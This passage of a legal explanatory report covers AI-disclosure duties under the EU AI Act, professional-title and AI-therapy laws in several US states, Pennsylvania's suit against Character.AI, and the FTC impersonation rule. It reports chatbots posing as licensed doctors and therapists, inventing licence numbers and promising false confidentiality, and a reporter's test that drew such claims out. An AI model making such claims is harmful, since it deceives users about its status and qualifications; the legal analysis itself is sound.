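- companion chatbots to which users may become attached;
- financial advice, insurance, legal assistance, health advice and complaints handling, where there is a greater risk of misleading people;
- AI agents whose actions people need to be aware of and control.

Sophie works in insurance, and a call about a disputed bill may also count as complaints handling. Northgate should therefore plan for reminders, but the guidelines do not specify how often. The American three-hour interval would produce no reminder during a ten-minute call. Northgate might do better to have Sophie repeat that it is an AI just before it gives its answer on the claim.

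For voice systems, the Commission also recommends reminders in longer conversations, particularly after an interruption or when the system's role changes. Suppose Sophie finishes helping a caller with her knee scan claim and starts to offer her dental cover. A reminder would be well timed here, but it would only need to repeat that Sophie is an AI. The recommendation doesn't require Sophie to say that it is now selling.

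Providers must also ensure that a system discloses that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that someone is confused. This duty is broader than Utah's, which would not apply if a caller merely remarked that Sophie sounded tired. Under the guidelines, Sophie should respond to that remark by telling the caller that it is an AI. This is harder to engineer than an opening announcement, because the system has to recognise a misunderstanding that the caller never states.

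Learning that Sophie is an AI does not entitle the caller to speak to a human instead. Before the Commission proposed new consumer rules in November 2026, the legal blog Inside Privacy reported that EU consumers had no general right to human contact when dealing with a business's chatbot. California's AB 1609 is more favorable to callers here.

### The two exceptions

A provider does not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The test comes from EU consumer law, where courts use it to describe the average consumer. A provider that relies on the exception has to identify everyone likely to use its system, not just its target customers, and show that the average member of this group would realise it is an AI.

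The European Commission accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional software developers, who have no reason to expect a human, but not for helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for a human's. Sophie has a natural voice and a woman's name, and anyone insured by Northgate may call, so the exception would not apply.

The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", because people may know that chatbots exist without recognising the one they are talking to, and because AI systems are becoming harder to distinguish from humans. In Maine, the duty could shrink as people come to expect machines, but the Commission does not accept this for the EU duty.

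The Commission also says that the provider of a system open to the general public cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others less likely to recognise the AI. This is difficult to reconcile with a test based on the average member of the audience, since almost every public service has some vulnerable users. But it protects the people most likely to be deceived, and a provider can avoid the issue by disclosing the AI in one sentence at the start of a conversation.

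The law enforcement exception covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The clearest example is an AI that works undercover for investigators, since a notice would defeat its purpose. The authorising law has to specify when such use is permissible and protect the rights of third parties. The exception may also cover public authorities other than the police. Although fraud is a crime, Northgate could not let Sophie pose as a human to catch dishonest claimants unless a law authorised this use.

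The exception does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. A police chatbot that takes a burglary report and a bank's automated fraud hotline must therefore both identify themselves as AI.

### Fines and the status of the guidelines

A company that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. If Northgate had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. A small firm with a turnover of €4 million could owe at most €120,000. When setting a fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

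National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, enforce most of this. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, including a caller who discovers that they were talking to an AI system.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had not formally adopted the guidelines when it published them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission would adopt them once all the language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from then. The duties in the Act did not depend on the guidelines being adopted.

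The guidelines are still likely to affect businesses. *EU AI Act Update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, calls them of key importance to providers and authorities. A provider that ignored them would risk an investigation, though it could argue in court that the Act requires less.

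That argument would be strongest where the guidelines add to the Act's wording. Article 50(5) requires people to be informed by the first interaction and does not mention reminders, so a provider could claim that one good notice fulfils its duty. The Commission could reply that people who have forgotten the notice or never understood it are not properly "informed". This is more convincing for a distressed person who talks to a companion chatbot for hours than for someone who makes a short call about a bill.

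### How consumer law reaches further

Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place, and EU consumer law covers much more about the capacity an AI acts in. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires every member state to prohibit businesses from misleading consumers. It applies before, during and after a sale, and it protects decisions about whether to exercise a contractual right, including a policyholder's decision to pursue or drop a claim. The directive therefore covers Sophie's call about the knee scan, which falls outside California's bot law.

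Article 6(1)(f) of the directive forbids misleading consumers about "the nature, attributes and rights of the trader or his agent". Its examples include identity, qualifications, status, approval and affiliation. Sophie would be making a false claim about its qualifications if it said it was a nurse, and about its affiliation if it said it worked for an independent patients' charity. Even a true statement can break the rule if the overall presentation deceives people, so "care adviser" could be misleading without being false.

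Northgate would probably not gain much by arguing that software cannot be an "agent", a word the directive does not define. Telling callers they are speaking to a nurse also misrepresents Northgate's service, and the same article forbids misleading claims about customer assistance and complaint handling. It also forbids misleading consumers about the extent of a trader's commitments, which could cover saying "I can approve that" if Sophie has no such power.

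A false statement breaches Article 6 only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. Suppose Sophie says the scan was medically unnecessary, and the caller drops her claim because she believes a nurse told her so. The lie about Sophie's role has then affected the caller's decision. It is harder to show that a lie about AI status alone had such an effect, particularly if everything else Sophie said was true. Article 50 avoids this difficulty because it requires the notice even if it would not change anyone's decision.

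Article 7 of the directive also bars a business from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. A consumer authority could argue that callers need to know that their "care adviser" applies the insurer's policy on costs. The directive does not settle this, so a court would have to consider the context of the call. The directive is more specific about invitations to purchase, meaning offers with enough detail for the consumer to buy. These must identify the trader and any other trader on whose behalf it is acting, unless this is already apparent. If Sophie offered dental cover from a partner company, Northgate would have to name the partner.

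Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair whatever their effect on consumers. Point 22 prohibits traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers or creating the false impression that they are not acting for business purposes. Northgate would break this rule if it ran an AI account that posed as a satisfied policyholder in a patients' forum, or if it offered an "independent AI guide to health insurance" that secretly promoted its own policies. The guide's name would reveal that it was an AI, so Northgate could comply with Article 50 while deceiving users about whose interests the guide served.

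Authorities can stop a misleading practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the business acted intentionally or negligently. They can also require a business to substantiate its factual claims and treat them as inaccurate if it fails to.

The directive protects only consumers, though, so a hospital's billing manager who rang Sophie would receive the AI notice but could not rely on the directive. It also does not change contract law. An authority could penalise Northgate because Sophie falsely promised to pay for the scan, but the directive does not determine whether that promise binds Northgate.

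The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies in every member state without national legislation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could then investigate some widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they pass it as it stands, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

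The proposal also contains rules on automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press report, that a business offering such a system would have to let consumers choose how much the system may do alone. They could approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, such as those above a maximum price, or let the system conclude contracts without approval. When the system asked for approval, it would have to state the price and identify the trader.

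Under these rules, an AI's authority would be visible only to the consumer who grants it. For example, someone who shops through an AI would know what it may buy for her, but not whether an insurer's AI can approve her claim.

### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also focus on AI status. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as medical care and loan decisions, so the notice gives users some idea of what is at stake. Businesses do not have to tell users whom the AI acts for or who makes the final decision. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to make clear that users were dealing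 with an AI, with further reminders at first use, at each new login and when users showed signs of dependence. Like the similar reminders in American companion chatbot laws, these disclose AI status but not the AI's role, principal or authority.

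## Claims to be a doctor, therapist or lawyer

Laws on AI status let operators describe a chatbot's job almost any way they like, as long as people know it is a chatbot. However, several American states have older rules on claiming to belong to a licensed profession, and they have recently extended these rules to AI.

Three kinds of rule apply to such claims:

- Title protection reserves certain words for people who hold the licence. Sophie would break such a rule by calling itself a nurse, even if it only read out the balance on a bill.
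- A ban on unlicensed practice reserves certain work for licence holders. Sophie could break it by telling a caller to halve her dose of blood pressure tablets, even if it never claimed to be a nurse.
- Duties on licensed people who use AI apply to real professionals. A psychologist who lets a chatbot talk to patients may have to tell them so, and some states do not allow it at all.

### Reserved titles in California

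California's Medical Practice Act restricts the use of "doctor", "physician", "Dr." and "M.D." by people without a medical licence, and other parts of the same code protect titles such as "psychologist" and "psychotherapist". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) traces these prohibitions to 1980 and notes that they explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers. A company whose chatbot claimed to be a doctor could therefore argue that the company itself had made no such claim.

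The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains two rules. One makes the existing title rules for health professions enforceable against any person or entity that "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the reserved words to suggest it holds a licence. The other prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments that the AI offers.

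An AI that says "I'm Dr Sophie" would break the first rule. The second covers a business that puts "Our nurses are here to help" above a chat window where only an AI replies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) quotes the bill's author, who gave the example of a "nurse advice" telephone line, where callers should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse will answer. An AI on such a line could deceive callers without describing itself, because the line's name already suggests that they will reach a nurse.

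Both rules apply to a system's advertising and to its "functionality". Northgate could keep every reserved word off its website and still break the law if Sophie claimed to have a nursing licence during a call. The text does not require intent, so it is much easier to enforce than California's 2018 bot law.

However, the law covers only terms, letters and phrases. The Senate committee was worried about social media videos in which lifelike AI avatars pose as medical experts to sell unproven products. An avatar that called itself a physician would break the law, but if it only wore a white coat and a stethoscope, a licensing board would have difficulty finding a prohibited "term, letter, or phrase".

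The words "develops or deploys" clearly cover Northgate, which deploys Sophie. They might also cover the company that trained Sophie's model, but the statute does not settle this, and that company could argue that it developed a general model and that Northgate's instructions made it act as a nurse. A company that builds the model, runs the app and offers the characters to the public could not make this argument.

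The licensing board for the relevant profession enforces AB 489. The Medical Board would handle an AI system that claims to be a doctor, and the Board of Registered Nursing would handle one that claims to be a nurse. A board may seek an injunction or restraining order, along with any other remedy the law already gives it. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so if Sophie called itself a nurse three times in one call, Northgate would have committed three violations.

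Licensing boards know which words the public associates with their professions, but they mostly discipline people who fear losing their licence, and a software company doesn't have one. AB 489 also sets no fine of its own, so an injunction may often be a board's most useful tool. If a chatbot uses a title that belongs to no particular profession, it may be unclear which board should act.

The bill passed the Assembly by 79 votes to 0, and the Senate committee knew of no opponents. Its supporters included the California Medical Association and the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. The rule places little burden on an honest business, since it requires no notice and lets the AI discuss health.

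AB 489 covers only health professions. A chatbot that claims to be a lawyer falls under California's separate rules on who may practise law.

### Germany's title offence

Section 132a of Germany's Criminal Code is an example of an older law on titles that has not been adapted for AI. It punishes people who use certain titles without authorisation, including doctor, psychotherapist, pharmacist, lawyer and tax adviser, with a fine or up to a year in prison. It also covers confusingly similar titles.

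German courts understand "using" a title as claiming it for oneself. If a Northgate employee writes "You are Dr Sophie, a physician" in the system prompt, the employee has claimed the title for software, and a defence lawyer would argue that this falls outside the offence. German criminal law punishes only human beings, so neither the software nor Northgate could be convicted. The offence also requires intent, so a prosecution would be even less likely to succeed if the model had invented the title without instruction.

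A German authority or competitor would probably have more success under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which apply to the business itself and cover false claims about qualifications.

### Bans on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The statutes it counts as bans are rather different from one another.

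Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bans anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. An app that offered to treat depression would break this law even if it disclosed on every screen that it was an AI and had no licence.

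Nevada's 2025 statute, AB 406, prohibits companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. It also prohibits them from representing, even by implication, that an AI system can provide such care or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The civil penalty is up to $15,000.

Tennessee's law is closer to title protection. It bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system is a qualified mental health professional or can act as one. A company might therefore be able to offer conversations in Tennessee that Illinois forbids, as long as it doesn't make those claims about the system.

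Supporters of a full ban on practice think the service is dangerous even if a company describes it honestly. The California Psychological Association told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a therapy-style chatbot its members tested did not respond properly to suicidal statements or to threats of violence from a user who described bullying.

But the same committee also described a Dartmouth College experiment with 210 people on a chatbot called Therabot. In the group that used it, depression symptoms fell by 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Researchers built Therabot to treat such symptoms, so its results are weak evidence about a character that a stranger made on an entertainment site. They do show the benefits people may lose if a law bans AI from practicing therapy. Title protection would leave an honestly described Therabot available to people who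 cannot find or afford a therapist, whereas Illinois would require a licensed professional to conduct the therapy.

A ban on practice also has to distinguish therapy from kindness. When Sophie consoles the man whose wife has cancer, that may well improve his state of mind, but Northgate is offering him insurance, not therapy. A companion app that advertises "someone to talk to when you're low" is much closer to offering therapy.

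Several companion chatbot laws forbid claims to provide mental health care. Nebraska's ban applies only to an operator that knowingly programs its service to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. An operator could avoid the ban by leaving the claim implicit, or by arguing that the model made the claim without being programmed to.

Colorado extends its ban beyond mental health to other licensed professions, including lawyers and dietitians. An AI companion that helped a tenant answer an eviction notice, for example, could not present itself as an attorney. Most customer service systems are exempt from the companion laws, so general professional and consumer law would set the limits for a system like Sophie.

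### When the professional is real

A licensed professional who uses AI may describe their profession truthfully but still leave patients unsure whether a person or an AI is answering them. Utah addresses this with a stricter version of its disclosure rule. People providing services in a regulated occupation must disclose any use of AI that counts as a "high-risk" interaction, even if the customer doesn't ask.

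The definition of high risk covers the collection of sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data. It also covers personalised advice that people could reasonably rely on for significant decisions, such as financial, legal, medical or mental health advice. The professional must give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one begins.

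Suppose Northgate employs a licensed nurse in Utah to advise policyholders recovering from surgery, and the nurse has Sophie call them. Sophie would ask about pain and medicines and recommend what to do next, so the call should begin with a notice. A system that only told patients the clinic's opening hours would not need one under this rule.

Utah defines a regulated occupation as one that its Department of Commerce regulates and that requires a licence or state certification. Doctors, nurses and psychologists qualify. Lawyers do not appear to, because the state's Supreme Court licenses them. The statute still lists legal advice as an example of a high-risk interaction.

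Even with the notice, Utah requires people in regulated occupations to meet all the requirements of the occupation when they provide its services through AI. The nurse could not excuse bad advice by pointing out that Sophie had introduced itself as an AI.

A 2024 California law, AB 3030, places a similar duty on healthcare providers. Clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. According to the Assembly committee's account of the law, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout an online chat and be spoken at the beginning and end of a telephone call. The duty does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

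Illinois restricts how therapists use AI rather than relying on disclosure. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's written consent, for support such as transcribing sessions. The therapist may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the draft.

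### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has tried to stop chatbots from posing as doctors by using a statute that does not mention AI. On 1 May 2026, its Department of State and State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters mostly created by other users. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a governor. The suit came out of a task force that had been looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals since February. White (2026) reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* that officials had hinted at further suits.

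The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes one investigator's conversation with a character called Emilie. He opened a free account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from the many results. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

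The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid medical licence number, PS306189.

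The figure of 45,500 counts interactions, not people, and does not measure how many users asked Emilie about a licence or believed the answer. The conversation is still useful evidence because, although the investigator went looking for a psychiatrist and asked pointed questions, he did not write Emilie's character or tell it to claim a licence.

#### The legal theory

The state accuses the company, not Emilie, of practising medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so, by using a title or otherwise. It therefore combines a ban on unlicensed practice with title protection. According to the complaint, the company broke the act by allowing a character that presented itself as a licensed doctor to talk to the public.

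The state asked the court to order the company to stop, and did not ask for money. The state does not have to show that anyone suffered harm, which helps because its main witness was an investigator who had pretended to be ill. If the court finds a violation, the act requires it to forbid the practice "unless and until" the offender has a licence. A company cannot qualify as a doctor, so the order would in effect be permanent.

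The weak point in the state's case is attributing the character's claims to the company. Dechert, a law firm, notes that a user created Emilie. Character Technologies could argue that it never claimed to be a doctor and only hosted a character someone else created. It might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The state's best answer is that the company's own model, not a user, produced the number PS306189 during the conversation, as well as the claim to a degree from Imperial College. The dispute would be simpler under AB 489, whose title rules apply directly to those who develop or deploy the system.

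The company replied publicly that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play, and that disclaimers in its chats make this clear. The investigator had also set up a character to talk to Emilie, so the company can present the whole exchange as a story between two invented people. The trouble with this defence is that Emilie's description cast the user as a patient, whereas an actor who plays a doctor on television does not ask viewers for their symptoms. A user with depression could play the patient without inventing anything.

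Courts may also have to consider whether constitutional protection for speech covers chatbot output. The argument that it does is stronger against a ban on all fictional doctors than against an order to stop giving out licence numbers.

#### What has happened since

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in the case. On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process for reorganising or selling a business. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

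American bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company but exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania should still be able to seek its order. A sale could cause more difficulty, because an order against the old owner would not necessarily bind the new one, and Pennsylvania might have to start again. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, with a court hearing still to come in December.

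The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that 40 attorneys general filed on 14 October. They asked for safety and privacy protections in any sale, partly because a buyer could reverse measures Character.AI had adopted voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists chatbots posing as doctors among the matters the states want any sale to address.

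The bankruptcy has also exposed a harm to privacy, largely separate from the harm of bad medical advice. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a promise from a Character.AI therapist that consumer groups tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." People expect confidentiality from a therapist, and the law requires real therapists to provide it. The Assembly committee had warned in 2025 that companies such as Character.AI do not have to follow the medical privacy laws. Jones reports that by November 2026 the company was offering users' private conversations for sale or licence, along with other assets.

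### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

Other sites besides Character.AI have this problem. In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA published a test modelled on Pennsylvania's investigation (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter used online articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. He then chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, entered a description that would produce a doctor, gave it a list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

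Characters on the sites Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked for one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

The results differ in how much the reporter contributed. Talkie already offered visitors "Dr. Jenna", a character with more than 37,000 "connectors". The character said it had practised for five years and gave its licence number as 12345. Replika's character at first declined to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

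A user who gives a chatbot that instruction is unlikely to be fooled by the result, at least at first, so the Replika conversation is evidence of weak safeguards rather than deception. A reporter who asks for a licence number and gets one has shown that the system can produce it, but not how often ordinary users hear such claims or how they interpret those claims.

However, AI systems sometimes make these claims without being asked. The Assembly committee found a Character.AI character called "Therapist" that opened its conversations by stating that it was a licensed and certified counsellor.

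Kindroid told Spotlight PA that a character set up as a physician produces plausible output to match the role, just as it might invent a patient's history, and that the model cannot check the medical board's register. This is a fair account of how the false licence numbers arise, but it also means a company that allows physician characters should expect them to invent such numbers. The results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that developers can prevent this, and they could do so without keeping fictional doctors out of stories.

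A careful user could detect an invented licence number by looking it up. But according to a headline in the Shapiro Administration's round-up of press coverage, the bot gave the television station WNEP a real doctor's licence number, so a user who checked it would have found a genuine entry.

### Does an AI label cure a false licence claim?

It arguably does. Only human beings can hold a medical licence, so anyone who knows that Emilie is an AI should also know that it has no licence.

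This assumes that people know what the law allows, which is becoming less obvious. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Someone who has read about the pilot could reasonably believe that an AI has a licence in Pennsylvania, especially if it supplies a licence number. The AI label would correct any belief that the chatbot is human, but not the belief that it is licensed. The label might even make the false claim more believable, because the chatbot has just given accurate information about itself.

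A warning that the conversation is fiction is more relevant because it also applies to the claimed licence. In 2025 Character.AI told users in a small line at the bottom of the screen, "This is A.I. and not a real person", and asked them to treat what the chatbot said as fiction. The California Psychological Association considered this inadequate. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she was not convinced such disclaimers get through to users.

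The licence claim is also likely to be more convincing than the warning, because it is specific and comes just when the user asks about it. The warning is the same in every chat and covers everything the character says, including true statements about the symptoms of depression. A company that wants users to believe the warning should not let its character claim to be licensed.

The effect of the label on liability depends on the rule.

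| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AB 489, reserved titles | Forbids reserved wording that implies possession of a health licence | Little, if the wording still implies a licence |
| AB 489, implied human | Forbids wording that implies a licensed human provides the care | Usually decisive, unless the wording suggests a human behind the AI |
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Forbids practising medicine, or claiming to have authority to, without a licence | Undecided |
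| Illinois's therapy act | Forbids therapy that no licensed professional conducts | None |
| Utah's rule on regulated occupations | Requires notice of AI in high-risk interactions | Meets the duty if the notice is prominent and comes at the right time |

A court applying Pennsylvania law would have to decide whether a chatbot can "hold forth" as a doctor while the same screen displays a warning not to believe it. The better view is that a general warning should not excuse a specific false licence number, because the public protects itself by checking licences and a false number defeats that check.

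The company DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", a label that revealed the service was an AI but still misled people. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, objected to what "lawyer" implied about the quality of the work. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

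### Borderline phrases

"AI doctor" raises the same difficulty in medicine. In California, the "AI" makes it hard to argue that the phrase implies a licensed human, but "doctor" is still a reserved word. If the product asks about chest pain and suggests a diagnosis, people expect "doctor" to mean a licensed physician, so the phrase can't be defended by comparing it to "computer doctor" or "plant doctor", which nobody mistakes for medical qualifications. It is safer for an operator to avoid the phrase.

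A true statement can also imply that an AI holds a licence. Suppose an app advertises that its AI "passed the medical licensing exam" because the model answered enough of the questions correctly. Passing an exam is only one of the conditions for a licence, but many readers will not know that. AB 489 restricts wording that implies a licence, so the company might still violate it even though the statement is true.

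"Health coach" is a much safer title because California does not license health coaches and no health board reserves the phrase. The risk comes from what the coach does. Encouraging a user to walk more is ordinary coaching, but telling him to stop taking insulin could be unlicensed practice. In Illinois, a "wellness coach" that treated anxiety would probably be providing therapy regardless of its title.

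Sophie's title, "care adviser", is the hardest to classify. It contains no reserved word and does not name a profession. If Sophie has already identified itself as an AI, the title hardly implies that a licensed human is giving the advice. A California board would therefore have a weak case under AB 489 if Sophie only explained what the policy covered. The case would be stronger if Northgate advertised "clinical care advisers" or if Sophie said, "In my professional opinion, you don't need the operation." That statement could also count as unlicensed practice, because Sophie would be assessing the caller's medical needs.

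The phrase may also lead the caller to think that Sophie is on her side. Title protection does not prevent this mistake, because it does not depend on a professional licence. "AI claims assistant" would describe the job better, and Northgate would lose only the warmth of the word "care".

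## Posing as a particular person, company or public body

Impersonation is a false claim to be an identifiable person or organisation, or to be affiliated with one. Character.AI's Emilie does not fit this definition because it claimed to be a psychiatrist but did not claim to be a particular one. A chatbot comes closer to impersonation when it gives out a real doctor's licence number, as one reportedly did to the television station WNEP, because the number belongs to a particular person.

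Impersonation also differs from hiding AI status. Sophie could pass for a human clerk without impersonating anyone, because no real Sophie works at Northgate. An AI run by fraudsters could open a call with "I'm the AI assistant of the Internal Revenue Service", the American tax authority. It would then disclose that it is an AI but misstate its principal.

### The American rule on posing as a business or public body

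The main American rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took effect on 1 April 2024. Its text and the FTC's reasons for it appear in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The rule forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a business or government body, or as an officer of one. It also forbids misrepresenting an affiliation with a business or government body, including endorsement or sponsorship. The rule covers both explicit and implied claims.

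"Business" includes charities and other non-profit organisations, and "officer" includes employees and agents. Even if software cannot legally be an agent, a bot that calls itself "your bank's virtual agent" implies an affiliation with the bank.

The false claim must be material, which the rule defines as likely to affect a person's "choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". The FTC added this condition after the Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the draft appeared to outlaw going to a Halloween party dressed as an FTC commissioner. The rule does not define "falsely", but the FTC explained that a claim breaches the rule only if it misleads consumers who are acting reasonably. A chatbot that plays a bank manager in a comedy game therefore does not breach the rule, unless players could mistake it for their own bank and act on what it tells them.

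Falsely claiming affiliation with a company is a subtler offence than posing as it. For example, a comparison site's AI might tell callers that Northgate recommends the site when Northgate has never heard of it. The AI has invented an endorsement without posing as Northgate. The FTC's examples of impersonation include a call from "card member services", which names no company but leads people to think of their card issuer. The FTC declined to write a fixed list of examples into the rule, citing voice cloning as a reason to keep them open-ended.

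The FTC does not have to prove intent, so a firm can break the rule through a 
claim of affiliation that its AI model generates without being instructed to. Suppose a firm sells private health plans through a chatbot, and a customer asks whether the plan comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If the chatbot's answer is yes, the firm has probably broken the rule even if its instructions never mentioned Medicare, and the FTC could seek compensation for customers who lost money. To obtain civil penalties as well, the FTC would have to show that the firm knew its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances implied it knew. A firm that had read transcripts of these conversations and left the chatbot running would find it hard to deny that it knew.

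Impersonating a business to deceive its customers was already illegal under the FTC Act. The rule mainly gives the FTC a faster way to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of winning refunds in court. Without a rule, the FTC must first obtain a final order against the offender, possibly after an appeal, and then sue again and prove fraud or dishonesty. Under the rule, it can go directly to a federal court for refunds and for penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. Victims cannot sue under the rule, but they keep their rights under other laws.

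The rule does not require disclosure. An AI can comply without ever saying whom it works for, unless something else, such as a logo or a lookalike web address, implies that it works for someone it doesn't.

No prominent case has yet tested the rule on a conversational AI. In September 2025, *FTC Updates* (2025) reported a more typical affiliation fraud case, in which proposed orders would ban two men from the debt relief industry over a student loan scheme that allegedly advertised a false government affiliation. AI played no reported part in the scheme.

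The best-known American case of AI impersonation was pursued under other laws. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice suggested that they not vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges that included impersonating a candidate. The FTC's rule was not yet in force, and it would not have covered the calls anyway because it excludes political and other non-commercial speech.

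### The stalled extension to individuals and toolmakers

On the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal was aimed at romance scams and calls from fraudsters who pretend to be a grandchild in trouble, and the FTC warned in a press release that AI-generated deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge" such fraud. A second proposal would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, customers would use for illegal impersonation.

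The proposal on suppliers met strong opposition. According to a December notice in the Federal Register (2024), trade groups argued that it would oblige companies to police the misuse of their products and would discourage useful products. TechFreedom, a think tank, asked whether section 230's protection for websites would also shield AI tools. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, objected to holding companies liable for misuse they merely had reason to know about. But the firm and one of the trade groups supported covering the impersonation of individuals.

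These objections are stronger for some products than for others. A company that trains a general language model has reason to know that someone will use it for fraud, and a loose reading of the proposal could make the company liable for every such use. The objections are weaker for a service that clones any voice from a short recording without checking whether the speaker agreed. Supporters of liability also argued that many fraudsters work abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but buy services from American companies.

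In the same notice, the FTC said it would not proceed with supplier liability "at this time". It set a hearing on the impersonation of individuals for 17 January 2025, three days before a new president took office, but has not extended the rule to cover individuals. Counsel Stack's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, a legal database entry, still lists only the definitions and the bans on posing as government and as businesses. Lexaris' *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* reproduces the original definitions.

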